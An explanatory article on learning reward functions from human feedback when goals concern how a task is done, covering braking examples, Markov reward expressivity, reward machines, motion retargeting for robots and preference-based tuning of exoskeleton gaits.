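# Learning reward functions from human feedback when the goal is not a target state

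## Goals about the end and goals about the way there

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine learns a behaviour by trial and error, from numbers that score its attempts. Engineers usually write the reward function, the rule that produces these numbers. This is easy for a video game, because the game already keeps a score. It is much harder for a car that should give its passengers a comfortable drive, or for a robot that should walk the way people walk, because people can recognise these behaviours but cannot put them into a formula. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) write in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that in many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem. Researchers have therefore developed ways to learn the reward function from human feedback, such as a person's choice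 between two recorded attempts.

A car approaching a red light illustrates the basic terms. A state describes the machine and its surroundings at one moment, here the car's speed and its distance from the stop line. At each step the machine takes an action, such as pressing the brake with a certain force, and a new state follows, sometimes partly by chance. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one attempt. The reward function assigns a number to each step, and the return is the sum of these numbers over the trajectory. Training changes the policy to increase the expected return.

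Many formulations also make later rewards count for less. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) gives the usual version, which multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t before adding it to the sum, where γ is a number below 1 called the discount factor. The paper also gives the usual restriction on the reward function, which is that the reward for a step depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Researchers call such a reward Markov.

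### When a target state is enough

A target state is a state, or a set of values within it, that people tell the machine to reach or hold. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how machines represent goals, describe two standard ways to turn a target into a reward function. One is minus the distance to the target:

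R(s) = −α · D(φ(s), g)

Here φ(s) extracts the quantities that matter from the state s, g holds their target values, D measures the distance between the two, and α sets the scale. The other reward is 1 when the distance is below some tolerance and 0 otherwise. It is simpler, but a machine that starts with random actions may go a very long time without landing inside the tolerance. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), a study of simulated human arms that point at targets and press buttons, found that without the distance term, arms in the pointing task failed to approach the target and made random, uncontrolled movements.

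A reward can also combine the two forms. In *Composite Motion Learning with Task Control* (2023), a simulated character gets a reward of 1 within a radius of 0.5 around a goal location. Outside that radius, the reward is exp(−3 · |v − v*|² / |v*|²), where v is the character's velocity and v* is a target velocity that points at the goal. The formula doesn't specify how the limbs should move. The character gets 1 per step for moving at exactly the target velocity, about 0.47 for moving in the right direction at half the speed, and about 0.05 for standing still.

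A reward of this kind is enough if the person who sets the goal can name the quantities that matter, knows what values they should take, and does not care how the machine gets there. A target speed usually meets the first two conditions, since anyone can name speed and 1 metre per second is reasonable for a walking robot. It is less clear that people do not care how the robot moves, because a robot that hops at exactly 1 metre per second also meets the target.

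An engineer who wants a robot to move like a person can name the quantities to specify, which are the angles of the hips, knees and ankles at each moment, but nobody knows the right values. Angles recorded on a human body do not fit a robot without some translation, called retargeting, because the robot has a different embodiment, meaning its limbs, joints, masses and limits. *TaskNPoint* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot to hit a backhand, specifies the positions and velocities to be achieved as numbers and takes the movement of the body from a human demonstration. The reward has one part for achieving the numerical goal and another for following the demonstrated motion.

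A passenger who wants a comfortable drive cares about what happens on the way, even when the destination's exact coordinates are known. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (2022) gives the example of a two-legged robot that does chores around the house. Its owners may want it to walk more softly at night, though its destinations, such as the kitchen, are the same as during the day.

Softness could also be treated as a quantity with a target value. One version of the method in *Relative Behavioral Attributes* does roughly this, with a reward function that takes a target step size and a target softness as inputs. Few people know what number would be soft enough, but users don't have to supply one, because the method lets their feedback steer the behaviour over several rounds.

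### Two ways to stop a car

A reward function that describes only the end state cannot distinguish a gentle stop from a harsh one. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) must stop at a line 75 metres ahead. In drive A, the car brakes gently the whole way, at 1.5 m/s² for 10 seconds. In drive B, it cruises for 4 seconds, covering 60 metres, and then brakes at 7.5 m/s² for 2 seconds. That is about three quarters of the acceleration of gravity and close to an emergency stop. Both drives end in the same state, at the line with a speed of zero.

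If the reward is 1 for stopping at the line, with no discount, the two drives have the same return, so training favours neither. Any added incentive to arrive early gives B the higher return. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, B's reward is worth 0.53 at the start and A's is worth 0.35. The minus-distance reward also favours B, because the distance to the line, summed over time, is 250 metre-seconds for A and 190 for B. An engineer who added the distance term only to help the car find the line would have unintentionally given it an incentive to brake hard.

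The obvious repair is to charge for braking. A measured quantity that enters a reward function is a feature, and the number that says how much it counts is its weight. Take travel time and squared acceleration as the features:

cost = time + w × (acceleration squared, summed over time)

The reward is then the negative of the cost. Colas and colleagues treat such goals as a separate type, a weighted balance between objectives, and note that neither a distance nor a yes-or-no test can represent them. The acceleration term is 1.5² × 10 = 22.5 for Drive A and 7.5² × 2 = 112.5 for Drive B. A third drive, Drive C, cruises for 2 seconds and then brakes at 2.5 m/s² for 6 seconds, which also brings the car to rest at the line.

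| Drive | Cruising | Braking | Total time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 1.5 m/s² for 10 s | 10 s | 10 + 22.5w |
| B | 4 s | 7.5 m/s² for 2 s | 6 s | 6 + 112.5w |
| C | 2 s | 2.5 m/s² for 6 s | 8 s | 8 + 37.5w |

The formula ranks Drive A, the gentle one, above Drive B when 90w is greater than 4, that is, when w exceeds 0.044. But somebody has to supply w, which is the number of seconds of delay a person would accept to avoid one second of braking at 1 m/s². Very few people have an opinion on whether this should be 0.03 or 0.06, yet 0.03 selects the emergency stop and 0.06 selects the gentle drive.

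A badly chosen weight can also prevent the agent from doing the task at all. In the simulated-arm study, *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, the reward penalized muscular effort as well as distance from the target. With large effort weights, the arm failed to point inside the target, and under one of the effort formulas it stopped moving.

But most people could say which of two drives they would rather sit through. If someone prefers A to B, that implies w is above 0.044, even if the person has never heard of w. If the same person finds A a little slow and prefers C to it, then 10 + 22.5w must be greater than 8 + 37.5w, so w must also be below 0.133.

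This relies on the formula including the right features. All three drives brake abruptly, and a passenger who minds the jolt is judging by something the formula leaves out. Their answers would still produce a value for w, but it would be partly wrong.

### What a reward on single steps can express

The repair worked because acceleration is a property of a single step. An ordinary reward function can express a preference about the way there if that preference breaks down into penalties on separate steps. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) answers part of the mathematical question of which preferences can be expressed this way.

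Abel and colleagues separated the task from the reward, treating a person as first having a task in mind and then looking for a reward function that expresses it. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, or an ordering of trajectories. Ordering trajectories is the natural way to express preferences about how a goal is reached. In the paper's example, the agent should reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else reach a sub-goal in under twenty. For each of the three kinds of task, Abel and colleagues proved that some environments have tasks that no step-by-step reward function can express.

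Their clearest example has two states and two actions. The person accepts a policy only if it takes a different action in each state, so two policies are acceptable. Suppose some reward function made both of them optimal. Then both actions would have to be equally good in each state, since one optimal policy takes the first action there and the other takes the second. A policy that takes the same action in both states would therefore also be optimal, but the person had ruled that out. A more familiar case is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The state includes only the robot's position, and no reward function based on positions and moves ranks the four constant policies above all the others.

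The result depends partly on whether the reward function must make all acceptable policies equally optimal or only rank them above the unacceptable ones. If the only unacceptable policy is the one that takes the second action in both states, no reward function makes the other three exactly equal and optimal while making that one worse. But a small penalty for each use of the second action ranks all three above it, which would be enough for many purposes.

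To estimate how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in tiny environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets could not be expressed by any reward function, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This is good evidence that the problem extends beyond contrived examples, but weak evidence about driving, because people's wishes about driving are not a random set of policies.

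The paper also presents an efficient algorithm that, for any finite environment, finds a fitting reward function or reports that none exists. It tests the algorithm on a standard grid with a goal cell and a fire cell, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. Only two very cautious policies were acceptable, and both steer away from the fire whenever the agent is next to it and rely on a slip to make progress. With the algorithm's reward function, the agent quickly learned one of the two. The usual reward, plus 1 for the goal and minus 1 for the fire, led on average to slightly different policies. Both reward functions lead the agent to the goal, but they differ in how much risk it takes beside the fire.

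The algorithm needs the complete environment and the task in explicit form, which is a demanding requirement. Another theorem shows that a task can have a fitting reward function in each of several environments but no single one that fits them all, which is a bigger problem for a system that drives on many roads. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extended the negative results to three more families of tasks: those with several objectives, those in which risk matters as well as the average, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Step-by-step rewards cannot express most tasks in each family.

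### Adding memory

Abel and colleagues excluded reward functions that depend on the whole history. The number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that learning a reward over them is generally infeasible. But a rule about the past usually depends on only a small part of it, which can be added to the state. If the grid robot's state includes the direction of its last move, a reward of 1 for repeating that direction expresses "always move the same way". Colas and colleagues suggest the same approach for goals such as "jump twice", which can't be confirmed from a single snapshot.

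A passenger might want a rule that the car never brakes hard twice within a minute, where a hard brake is one above 4 m/s². Two cars reach the same junction at the same speed and both brake hard. The first car last braked hard 30 seconds ago and the second 90 seconds ago, so only the first has broken the rule. A step-by-step reward based on position, speed and action has to give both cars the same number. Adding a timer to the state that holds the seconds since the last hard brake began solves this. The reward is then minus 1 whenever a new hard brake begins while the timer is below 60, and 0 otherwise, which is still a step-by-step reward on a slightly larger state. The policy can use the timer too, so a car that has just braked hard can learn to leave a longer gap for the next minute.

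A reward machine is a systematic way to build such memory. It is a small set of memory states joined by arrows, each with a condition and a reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes it as keeping enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward into an ordinary one, and gives the example of a miner who must find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then go to market. The reward at the market is 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, so two miners on the same spot can earn different amounts. For some rules, a single bit of memory is enough. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) mentions the task of visiting two zones without ever touching lava, where the agent's final position cannot show whether it touched any.

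The braking rule also requires tracking time, which *About Time* (2025) makes possible by adding clocks to reward machines. With a clock, the machine needs only two memory states, one for "hard brake in the last minute" and one for "none". Without a clock, it would have to count the minute in steps, which takes about 600 states at ten steps a second. A finite machine cannot keep an open-ended count, and *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) proposes a richer kind of machine for tasks that need one.

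Someone still has to state the rule. Parac and Ardon and their co-authors use a language model to build the machine from a description in words, and a second model to detect from camera images which conditions hold. The second model is sometimes wrong, so their system keeps a probability for each memory state instead of committing to one. This saves the engineer a good deal of work, but it does not help a passenger who found a drive unpleasant and cannot say which events made it so.

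### Kinds of feedback

A passenger like that can still react to the drive in several ways. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat most of these reactions as choices from a set of options, where people are more likely to pick options with a higher reward. The options are sometimes explicit and sometimes have to be guessed. Metz and colleagues classify a similar range of feedback along nine dimensions, with a household robot as a running example. The main kinds of feedback are listed below.

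- A demonstration is a person's own performance of the task, which counts as better than the other trajectories the person could have produced.
- A comparison is a person's answer to the question which of two trajectories is better, or which of two clips, meaning short pieces of a trajectory.
- A rating is a mark for a single attempt, and people tend to give it relative to what they expected of the machine.
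- A correction changes what the machine was doing, as when someone pushes a robot arm onto a different path, and so ranks the new path above the old one.
- An intervention stops the machine, which implies that staying put from that moment on was better than carrying on.
- Words state the wish directly but need interpretation, because a robot that never moves at all has obeyed "do not go into the water".

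A learning algorithm can fit a reward function to human feedback like this, and the result is called a reward model. For comparisons, a formula links the rewards of the two options to the probability of each answer.

Different kinds of feedback give different information about the reward function. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. A person compares two paths to the same goal, one over the rug and one around it, and picks the second. This rules out every reward function in which walking on the rug is good. It gives no information about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration of the walk around the rug does give information about the goal, because the person could have gone anywhere else. Likewise, the preference for Drive A over Drive B constrains the weight on braking but not where the car should stop.

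In their simulations, Jeon and colleagues let the robot choose which kind of feedback to ask for. Demonstrations were the most informative early on, when the robot had little information about the reward, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. Starting with demonstrations requires a person who can perform the task. That works for a gentle stop at a red light, which most adults can demonstrate. Hardly anyone can demonstrate walking with a robot's legs, but people can still watch two attempts and say which looks more natural.

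## A walking robot: target speed and target joint positions

Engineers who train a legged robot to walk usually give it a speed to hold. The command has three numbers: forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. A typical reward for the forward speed is

r = exp(−(v − v*)² / σ²)

where v is the robot's speed, v* is the target, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the two move apart. With a target of 1 m/s and σ = 0.5 m/s, the robot gets 1 per step for walking at exactly the target speed, 0.85 at 0.8 m/s, 0.37 at half the speed and 0.02 for standing still. The sideways speed and the turning rate have terms of the same shape.

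This target can be stated with three numbers in familiar units, and anyone can check the result with a stopwatch and a tape measure. None of the numbers refers to a leg, so 1 m/s is the same target for a person, a humanoid or a four-legged robot, and an engineer can reuse this part of the reward on a new machine.

### What a target speed leaves open

Speed is step length times step rate, so a robot can walk at 1 m/s with two half-metre steps a second or four quarter-metre steps. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, simulated a simple two-legged walker at a fixed 0.2 m/s and found that the energy it used to cover a given distance varied with step length. Gaits with the same speed all get the same speed-tracking reward.

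Designers narrow the choice by subtracting penalties:

r = exp(−(v − v*)² / σ²) − a · (squared joint torques) − b · (squared change in the action) − c · (1 if the robot has fallen)

Torque is the twisting force that a motor applies at a joint, so the first penalty discourages wasteful and violent movement. The second discourages jerky commands, because it grows when an action differs a lot from the previous one. Other penalties are common too. *TaskNPoint*, the project that taught a humanoid to hit a backhand, penalizes the robot when its limbs collide with each other or a joint reaches the end of its range.

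Each penalty needs a weight, and weights that are too large can keep the robot from moving, as happened with the simulated arm. Standing still gets a reward of 0.02 per step and almost no penalty, so it is the better policy if the penalties for walking at the target speed total more than 0.98 per step. Designers usually find workable weights by trial and error, which is possible because they can see whether the robot walks.

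Well-chosen penalties remove the worst gaits, but they don't describe how a person walks. *TaskNPoint* argues that policies trained with tuned rewards in large simulations often move in unnatural and inefficient ways. The paper is promoting its own method over these, but its criticism fits the formula, which doesn't refer to a human gait.

### Copying joint angles

Rewarding a robot for matching a person's recorded joint angles fails to give it a human gait for several reasons. The robot may have fewer joints than the person, or joints that turn about other axes. Its joint limits differ, so some recorded angles may be out of range. Its parts also have different masses, so angles that keep a person upright can tip over a robot with a heavy battery in its chest. Robots also differ in where they set zero, so a straight knee may be 0° on one and 180° on another.

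Suppose that none of this applies, and the two bodies differ only in the length of their limbs. Take an arm that moves in a flat plane, with a shoulder, an elbow and a hand. The shoulder angle is the upper arm's angle above the horizontal, and the elbow angle is how far the forearm turns from the line of the upper arm. For link lengths L₁ and L₂ and angles q₁ and q₂, the hand is at

x = L₁ cos q₁ + L₂ cos(q₁ + q₂)
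y = L₁ sin q₁ + L₂ sin(q₁ + q₂)

If a person's upper arm and forearm are each 0.30 m long and their joint angles are 30° and 60°, their hand is at (0.26, 0.45) m. A robot with links of 0.40 m and 0.25 m at the same angles has its hand at (0.35, 0.45) m, nearly 9 cm away, so it would miss a cup the person was holding.

The robot can reach the cup, but only with other joint angles. Solving the two equations for the robot's links gives two solutions, about (32°, 76°) and about (88°, −76°), which bend the elbow in opposite directions. The table compares the three robot postures with the human one.

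| Robot's joint angles | Hand away from the human hand | Elbow away from the human elbow | Forearm turned from the human forearm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30°, 60° (copied) | 9 cm | 10 cm | 0° |
| 32°, 76° | 0 cm | 10 cm | 18° |
| 88°, −76° | 0 cm | 35 cm | 78° |

Copying the angles reproduces the direction of both links exactly but puts the hand in the wrong place. In the second row, the hand is in the right place but the forearm is tilted. No row can have zeros throughout, because the links have different lengths. The robot cannot match some human postures at all. For example, the person can fold the arm until the hand touches the shoulder, but the robot's hand cannot come closer than 0.15 m to its shoulder.

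Researchers call this the correspondence problem. *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* (Ebner von Eschenbach, Manela and colleagues, 2020) defines it as finding the actions that minimize the total distance between the learner's states and the demonstrator's over the movement. The answer therefore depends on how distance is measured. The paper's measure adds the distances between links in position and in direction, each with its own weight, and also compares velocities when the arms are moving. With such a measure, the copied angles are the best of the three postures if direction has a large enough weight, and (32°, 76°) is the best if position does.

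Ebner von Eschenbach and colleagues also rescale both arms to the same total length before comparing them. For the two arms above, this would move the robot's hand target out to (0.28, 0.49) m, which the robot reaches at about (37°, 62°). That target is reasonable if the person was waving, but useless if they were reaching for a cup. So somebody has to decide which aspects of the movement matter, and by how much, before "move like this person" can be turned into a target state.

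### Retargeting

Retargeting replaces the copied angles with the closest movement the robot can make. In 2020 Xue Bin Peng and colleagues used it to make a four-legged robot trot and pace like a dog. They paired points on the dog's body, such as the hips and feet, with points on the robot, and computed the joint angles that brought the paired points as close together as possible. The robot then learned in simulation to follow the resulting movement without falling over.

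*TaskNPoint* applies the same idea to a humanoid, the Unitree G1, and starts from ordinary video. Software first estimates the person's pose in each frame. These estimates have known errors, such as feet that seem to slide along the floor, and depth is hard to estimate from a single camera. Where several cameras filmed the same stroke, the method combines their estimates, giving less weight to each camera's estimate of distance along its own line of sight. A retargeting program then translates the movement to the robot's body.

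The result serves only as a reference, which the robot learns to follow while keeping its balance, using reinforcement learning in simulation. *TaskNPoint* also separates the part of the movement that must be exact from the rest. A tennis stroke succeeds or fails in the stretch of about 20 cm of the racket's path around contact with the ball. During that stretch, the robot gets additional rewards for the racket's position, direction of travel and orientation. These have the same exponential shape as the speed-tracking reward, and a smaller σ makes them stricter. Outside that stretch, only the reference movement and the penalties shape the swing. During training, the target point varies at random around the demonstrated one, so the robot has to depart from the demonstration to reach it.

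Training required one demonstration per skill and less than an hour on one graphics processor. The physical robot hit forehands and backhands against balls thrown by a person, kicked incoming footballs, and picked up boxes from new places. These results do not establish how human the movement looks to someone watching.

Retargeting is far from solved. The position paper *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues, 2026) lists it among four missing components of robot learning. (VLAs are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions.) People have recorded vast amounts of human movement, but the recordings don't contain the commands that would produce the same movement in a particular robot. Several of the paper's authors work for a robotics company, which may have an interest in this diagnosis, but the two-link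 arm shows why the gap exists.

### Comparing hands and tools instead of joints

A designer can avoid part of the problem by comparing something that both bodies have. For tasks done with the hands, this can be the position of the fingertips. Singh, Abbeel and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion*, built a reward on this comparison. Retargeting translates one recording at a time, and when the person is handling objects it often needs an accurate simulated copy of the scene. Singh and colleagues instead trained a model on 1,000 recordings of people handling objects, so that it predicts where the fingertips will go next. They then ran this model on the robot's own fingertip positions. The tracking reward is

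r = −‖k̂ − k‖²

where k̂ is the predicted position of a person's fingertips at the next step and k is where the robot's fingertips actually are. The robot also gets a reward for the task itself, such as lifting an object.

The same prediction model served three robot hands, one with four fingers and two with five, with 12 to 20 joint movements each. In simulation, robots trained with the tracking reward learned about as well as robots trained with a detailed reward that engineers had written for each task, while robots trained with the task reward alone failed to learn. The human data therefore served as reward shaping (extra reward for behaviour that helps the machine learn faster), and nobody had to specify a joint angle.

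Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Compositional Generalization for Embodied Manipulation*, make a similar comparison at the gripper, the tool at the end of the arm. They train robots to imitate demonstrations and use no reward function, but they directly measure how much the choice of comparison matters. One robot has learned to put a cup on a shelf, and a second robot, which has learned other skills, now has to handle the cup. Li and colleagues convert the first robot's joint commands into the position, orientation and opening of its gripper, then train the second robot's controller to reach the same gripper pose with its own joints. If a solver finds no joint angles that reach the pose, they drop that target.

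When each robot had learned only from its own joint commands, translating a command from one robot to another put the gripper 302 mm from the intended place. Training on shared gripper poses cut the error to about 4 mm. The effect on whole tasks was smaller. In one of the two simulators, success on robot-task combinations missing from the training data rose from 10–35% to 30–47%, depending on the underlying model. On practised combinations, success was already 75–97% and changed little. A shared gripper target therefore almost solves the positioning problem, but a robot must also see the cup and close the gripper at the right moment.

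Designers can go further and compare only what happens to the object. This works even for bodies that have almost nothing in common, because the cup ends up on the shelf whichever arm put it there. However, it doesn't constrain how the arm moves. That is acceptable for moving cups, but it leaves nothing to compare when the goal is to walk like a person, since the whole goal is the movement of the body.

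### Rewards learned across bodies

In each of these methods a person chose what to compare, but in *XIRL* (2021) an algorithm learns this from videos of different bodies performing the same task at different speeds. The algorithm learns to turn each video frame into a short list of numbers, so that frames from the same stage of the task get similar numbers whichever body is shown. The reward is minus the distance between the numbers for the current frame and the average for the final frames of the demonstrations.

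This is the minus-distance reward again, but the quantities it compares come from data. The learned reward worked for bodies that were absent from the training videos, and did significantly better than the other learned rewards in the comparison. It works for new bodies because it measures progress towards a finished task and discards the differences between bodies. A reward for moving like a person would have to keep some of those differences, and which ones isn't clear from the videos. In 2026, Karcini and colleagues still list rewards that can measure progress and detect success from video among the missing components.

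### Choosing a gait by feel

All these methods need a movement worth copying or a result that can be measured. Both may be missing for people who wear an exoskeleton, a powered frame around the limbs. Atalante, an exoskeleton made by the company Wandercraft, has 12 motorised joints and moves the wearer's legs for them. Software can generate humanlike gaits for two-legged robots, but Tucker and colleagues note that a person inside the machine is unlikely to prefer these gaits. They also recorded energy use, a common measure in this field, but couldn't infer preferences from it because wearers of Atalante don't have to make an effort to walk.

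So they asked the wearers to compare gaits. An optimisation program had computed a library of gaits in advance. Each gait specifies the movement of all 12 joints for a given step length, step duration and so on, and meets conditions for stable walking. Three able-bodied people each tried 20 gaits, with step lengths between 8 and 18 cm. After each one, they said whether they liked it more or less than the one before, and they could also ask for a longer or shorter step. They compared only consecutive gaits because people had trouble remembering more than two at once.

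An algorithm used the answers to estimate how much each wearer liked each step length. It gives one number to a whole gait rather than to each step, so the number is more like a return than a reward. The wearers then tried the gaits that the algorithm ranked best, middling and worst, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three wearers ranked the gaits in the same order as the algorithm.

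Step length is only one property of a gait, and the method became too slow beyond a few. With ten possible values for each of six properties, there are a million gaits to keep track of. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, solved this with an algorithm called LineCoSpar. It repeats four steps:

1. It takes the gait with the highest estimated score so far and draws a line through it in a random direction in the six-dimensional space of gaits.
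2. It updates its estimates for the gaits on that line and the gaits already in its records.
3. It draws one plausible set of scores from these estimates and picks the gait that comes out on top. Because the draw is random, gaits with uncertain scores also get a turn.
4. The wearer walks with this gait, compares it with the previous one, and can suggest a change.

The six properties were step length, step duration, step width, step height, and the pelvis's tilt to the side and to the front. Six able-bodied volunteers who had never worn an exoskeleton each tried 30 gaits in about an hour. They could walk with each gait for as long as they liked, repeat it, or say that they had no preference. The experimenters then tested the result, without telling the volunteers, by pairing the gait the method had picked as each person's favourite with four random gaits. Four people chose the favourite every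 time, one chose it three times out of four, and one chose it only once. The total was 20 out of 24, where guessing would give 12 on average. The method clearly learned something about most of the wearers, but beating a random gait is an easy test, and the method failed it for one person.

None of these people stated a joint position, and a speed-tracking reward would not have measured most of what they chose. Speed depends only on step length and duration, not on the other four properties. Different combinations of length and duration can also give about the same speed. One wearer's estimated favourite had steps of 13.7 cm that took 0.92 seconds and another's had steps of 16.1 cm that took 1.05 seconds, and both come to about 0.15 m/s.

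Tucker and colleagues then looked for a formula that would explain the choices. They fitted a cost with four terms, such as how far the swinging foot is from its next foothold, and tested it on each wearer after fitting it to the other five. For five wearers, it predicted between 62.5% and 100% of their choices. For the sixth, it predicted only 12.5%, far worse than guessing, which suggests that this person wanted roughly the opposite. A simpler cost that favours keeping the body's weight directly above the point of support predicted all of that person's choices. The exact percentages mean little with so few choices per person, but if two wearers have opposite tastes, no single set of weights can suit both.

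The wearers in both trials were able-bodied, but Atalante is meant to restore walking to people with impaired mobility. Tucker and colleagues expected people with paraplegia to have different preferences. They also noted that preferences may change over time, which one hour of walking is too short to show.

### Later trials

The same approach also works for robots that nobody wears. *POLAR* (2022) reports that people watched a two-legged robot, AMBER-3M, walk and judged which of two attempts was better. Their answers set the parameters of the program that generates the robot's gaits, and the same procedure tuned a powered leg prosthesis. The resulting walking was stable, efficient and natural. Of these trials, this one is closest to the problem of making a robot walk like a person.

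Most later work is on exoskeletons that assist a wearer who walks by their own effort, so the choice is about when and how strongly the motors push. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) learns a reward function for each user of the eWalk hip exoskeleton and adjusts the assistance while the person walks. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, tuned six parameters of a hip exoskeleton with 20 comparisons per session. Their five healthy participants preferred the tuned setting to a random one 90.7% of the time. The random settings they did choose tended to resemble the tuned one, so the test is harder when the random alternatives are close to the tuned setting. The tuned assistance also lowered energy use by about 15% compared with unassisted walking, but only two or three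 people took part in those measurements.

In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), eleven healthy people tuned a hip exoskeleton themselves, without a learning algorithm. They used a thumbstick to adjust four timings of its push as they walked, and stopped when they were satisfied, which took 10.9 minutes on average. The preferred timings differed between people by up to 22.5% of a stride. Participants used 16.6% less energy walking with their preferred timings than with the motors inactive.

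When the experimenters then shifted individual timings by up to 8% of a stride, energy use didn't change significantly, so a method that minimised energy would have had little basis for choosing among these settings. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the participants were also judging comfort. The participants may also have been nearly indifferent between neighbouring settings and stopped at one that was good enough.

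A preference found at one walking speed may not hold at another, and asking again at every speed is tiring. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, tested whether answers can be shared between similar conditions, using data from nine healthy people with ankle or elbow exoskeletons. Preferences tended to be more alike at nearby speeds and loads. With only five trials per condition, sharing brought the estimated preferences closer to those estimated from all the data. The average correlation between the two rose from 0.64 to 0.72 for the ankle and from 0.48 to 0.53 for the elbow. The analysis used recorded answers, so it did not test whether sharing gives people better assistance. In simulations where preferences changed abruptly between conditions, sharing made the estimates worse.

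Tuning by preference can also produce a setting that the person likes less than the starting one. *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* reports a series of case studies. In one, a person tuned an artificial ankle for comfort by judging whether each setting was better or worse than the last. At the end, this person could switch freely between the tuned setting, a generic one and the starting one, and liked the starting one best.

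## Asking people to write down goals and rewards

The exoskeleton wearers never had to put their wishes into a formula, but each had to walk with 20 or 30 gaits. It would be quicker if people could write down what they want before the machine starts to learn. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested how well people can do this. Most of the participants had no training in AI. The researchers compared two formats, a goal that describes the end state and a reward function, and expected people to do better with goals.

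### Goals and score tables

The study used three small simulated tasks. In the first, a robot picks up a suitcase and drops it off somewhere else. In the second, a robot stacks blocks on a table. In the third, a self-driving car picks up a passenger, drops them off and has to charge its battery. Each task has six or seven facts that are true or false at any moment, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase". Each task also has four or five actions, one of which ends the task.

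A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end. A reward function was a table with a score for each pair of a fact and an action. For example, the robot might get 50 points for ending the task while it is holding the suitcase. If several facts are true at once, their scores add up:

R(s, a) = the sum of R(f, a) over all facts f that are true in state s

Fifteen people watched a video of one behaviour in each task and wrote both a goal and a score table for it, which gave 45 of each. A goal counted as correct if it listed the necessary facts and nothing that was false at the end. For a score table, a program computed the trajectory with the highest return and checked whether it matched the video.

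The researchers also ran two smaller variants. One added animations to the videos to show when a fact became false. The other used only the suitcase task, and people scored facts alone, without actions.

| Version | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Main study, 15 people | 8 of 45 (18%) | 21 of 45 (47%) |
| Videos that showed facts becoming false, 5 people | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
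| Scores for facts without actions, 15 people | 10 of 15 (67%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |

The scoring slightly favoured rewards. A score table passed if the behaviour in the video tied with others for the highest return, whereas a goal that left out a necessary fact failed. But only four tables passed with a tie, and without them rewards would still be ahead in the main study, at 38%.

The most common mistake in the goals was to include a fact that is true for only part of the task. In the suitcase task, people listed "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot puts it down before the end. This goal is impossible to reach because all the facts in a goal have to be true at the same moment. A score table can include this fact, because points for something that happens along the way are added to the points for finishing.

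Rani and colleagues note that these goals read more like a procedure than an end state. Perhaps people want to say how the robot should get there, in whatever format they are given. The follow-up suggests a simpler explanation for at least some of the mistakes. Most goals were correct once the videos showed which facts became false, so many people in the main study may not have noticed those changes. Both explanations could be true, and five people are too few to separate them. A reward machine, which Rani and colleagues suggest as a promising format, could represent "first hold the suitcase, then put it down" directly.

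They also conclude from the last variant that including actions in the table helped people write rewards. This is doubtful, because people wrote correct rewards more often without actions (67%) than with them (47%), and the variant used only one of the three tasks.

Writing a reward as a score table took more effort than writing a goal. In the main study, people took 149 seconds on average to write a reward and 82 to write a goal, and they rated the mental demand at 12.7 for rewards and 9.4 for goals on a scale from 0 to 20. Thirteen of the 15 participants found goals easier to specify. Participants also seem to have felt more successful with goals, although far fewer of their goals than their rewards were correct, so people's preference is a poor guide to which format works.

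Reading the two formats was much easier than writing them. Another 15 people saw either a correct goal or a correct score table and chose which of three videos it would lead to. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for score tables, with no significant difference in the time they needed. Most of them also preferred goals.

These results are preliminary, as Rani and colleagues say. The samples are small, and the 73% and 67% in the second version differ by a single answer. The results may also depend heavily on the interface, since changing the videos reversed the comparison. The tasks were simple enough for people to consider every fact, and each action always had the same effect. The participants also described a behaviour that someone else had chosen, whereas a passenger would first have to work out what they want.

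The robots in the study could not get stuck in loops either, which protected people from a common error in writing rewards. If a robot gets points for putting a suitcase down and can pick it up again, it may earn more by repeating this than by finishing the task.

### A trajectory that no goal describes

Rani and colleagues also prove that some trajectories are optimal for a reward function but not for any goal. They define the best plan for a goal as the one with the fewest actions. Suppose a car takes three roads along the seafront to a place it could have reached by one direct road. Every fact that is true when the car arrives along the seafront is also true when it arrives by the direct road, which takes fewer actions, so the seafront route can't be the best plan for any goal.

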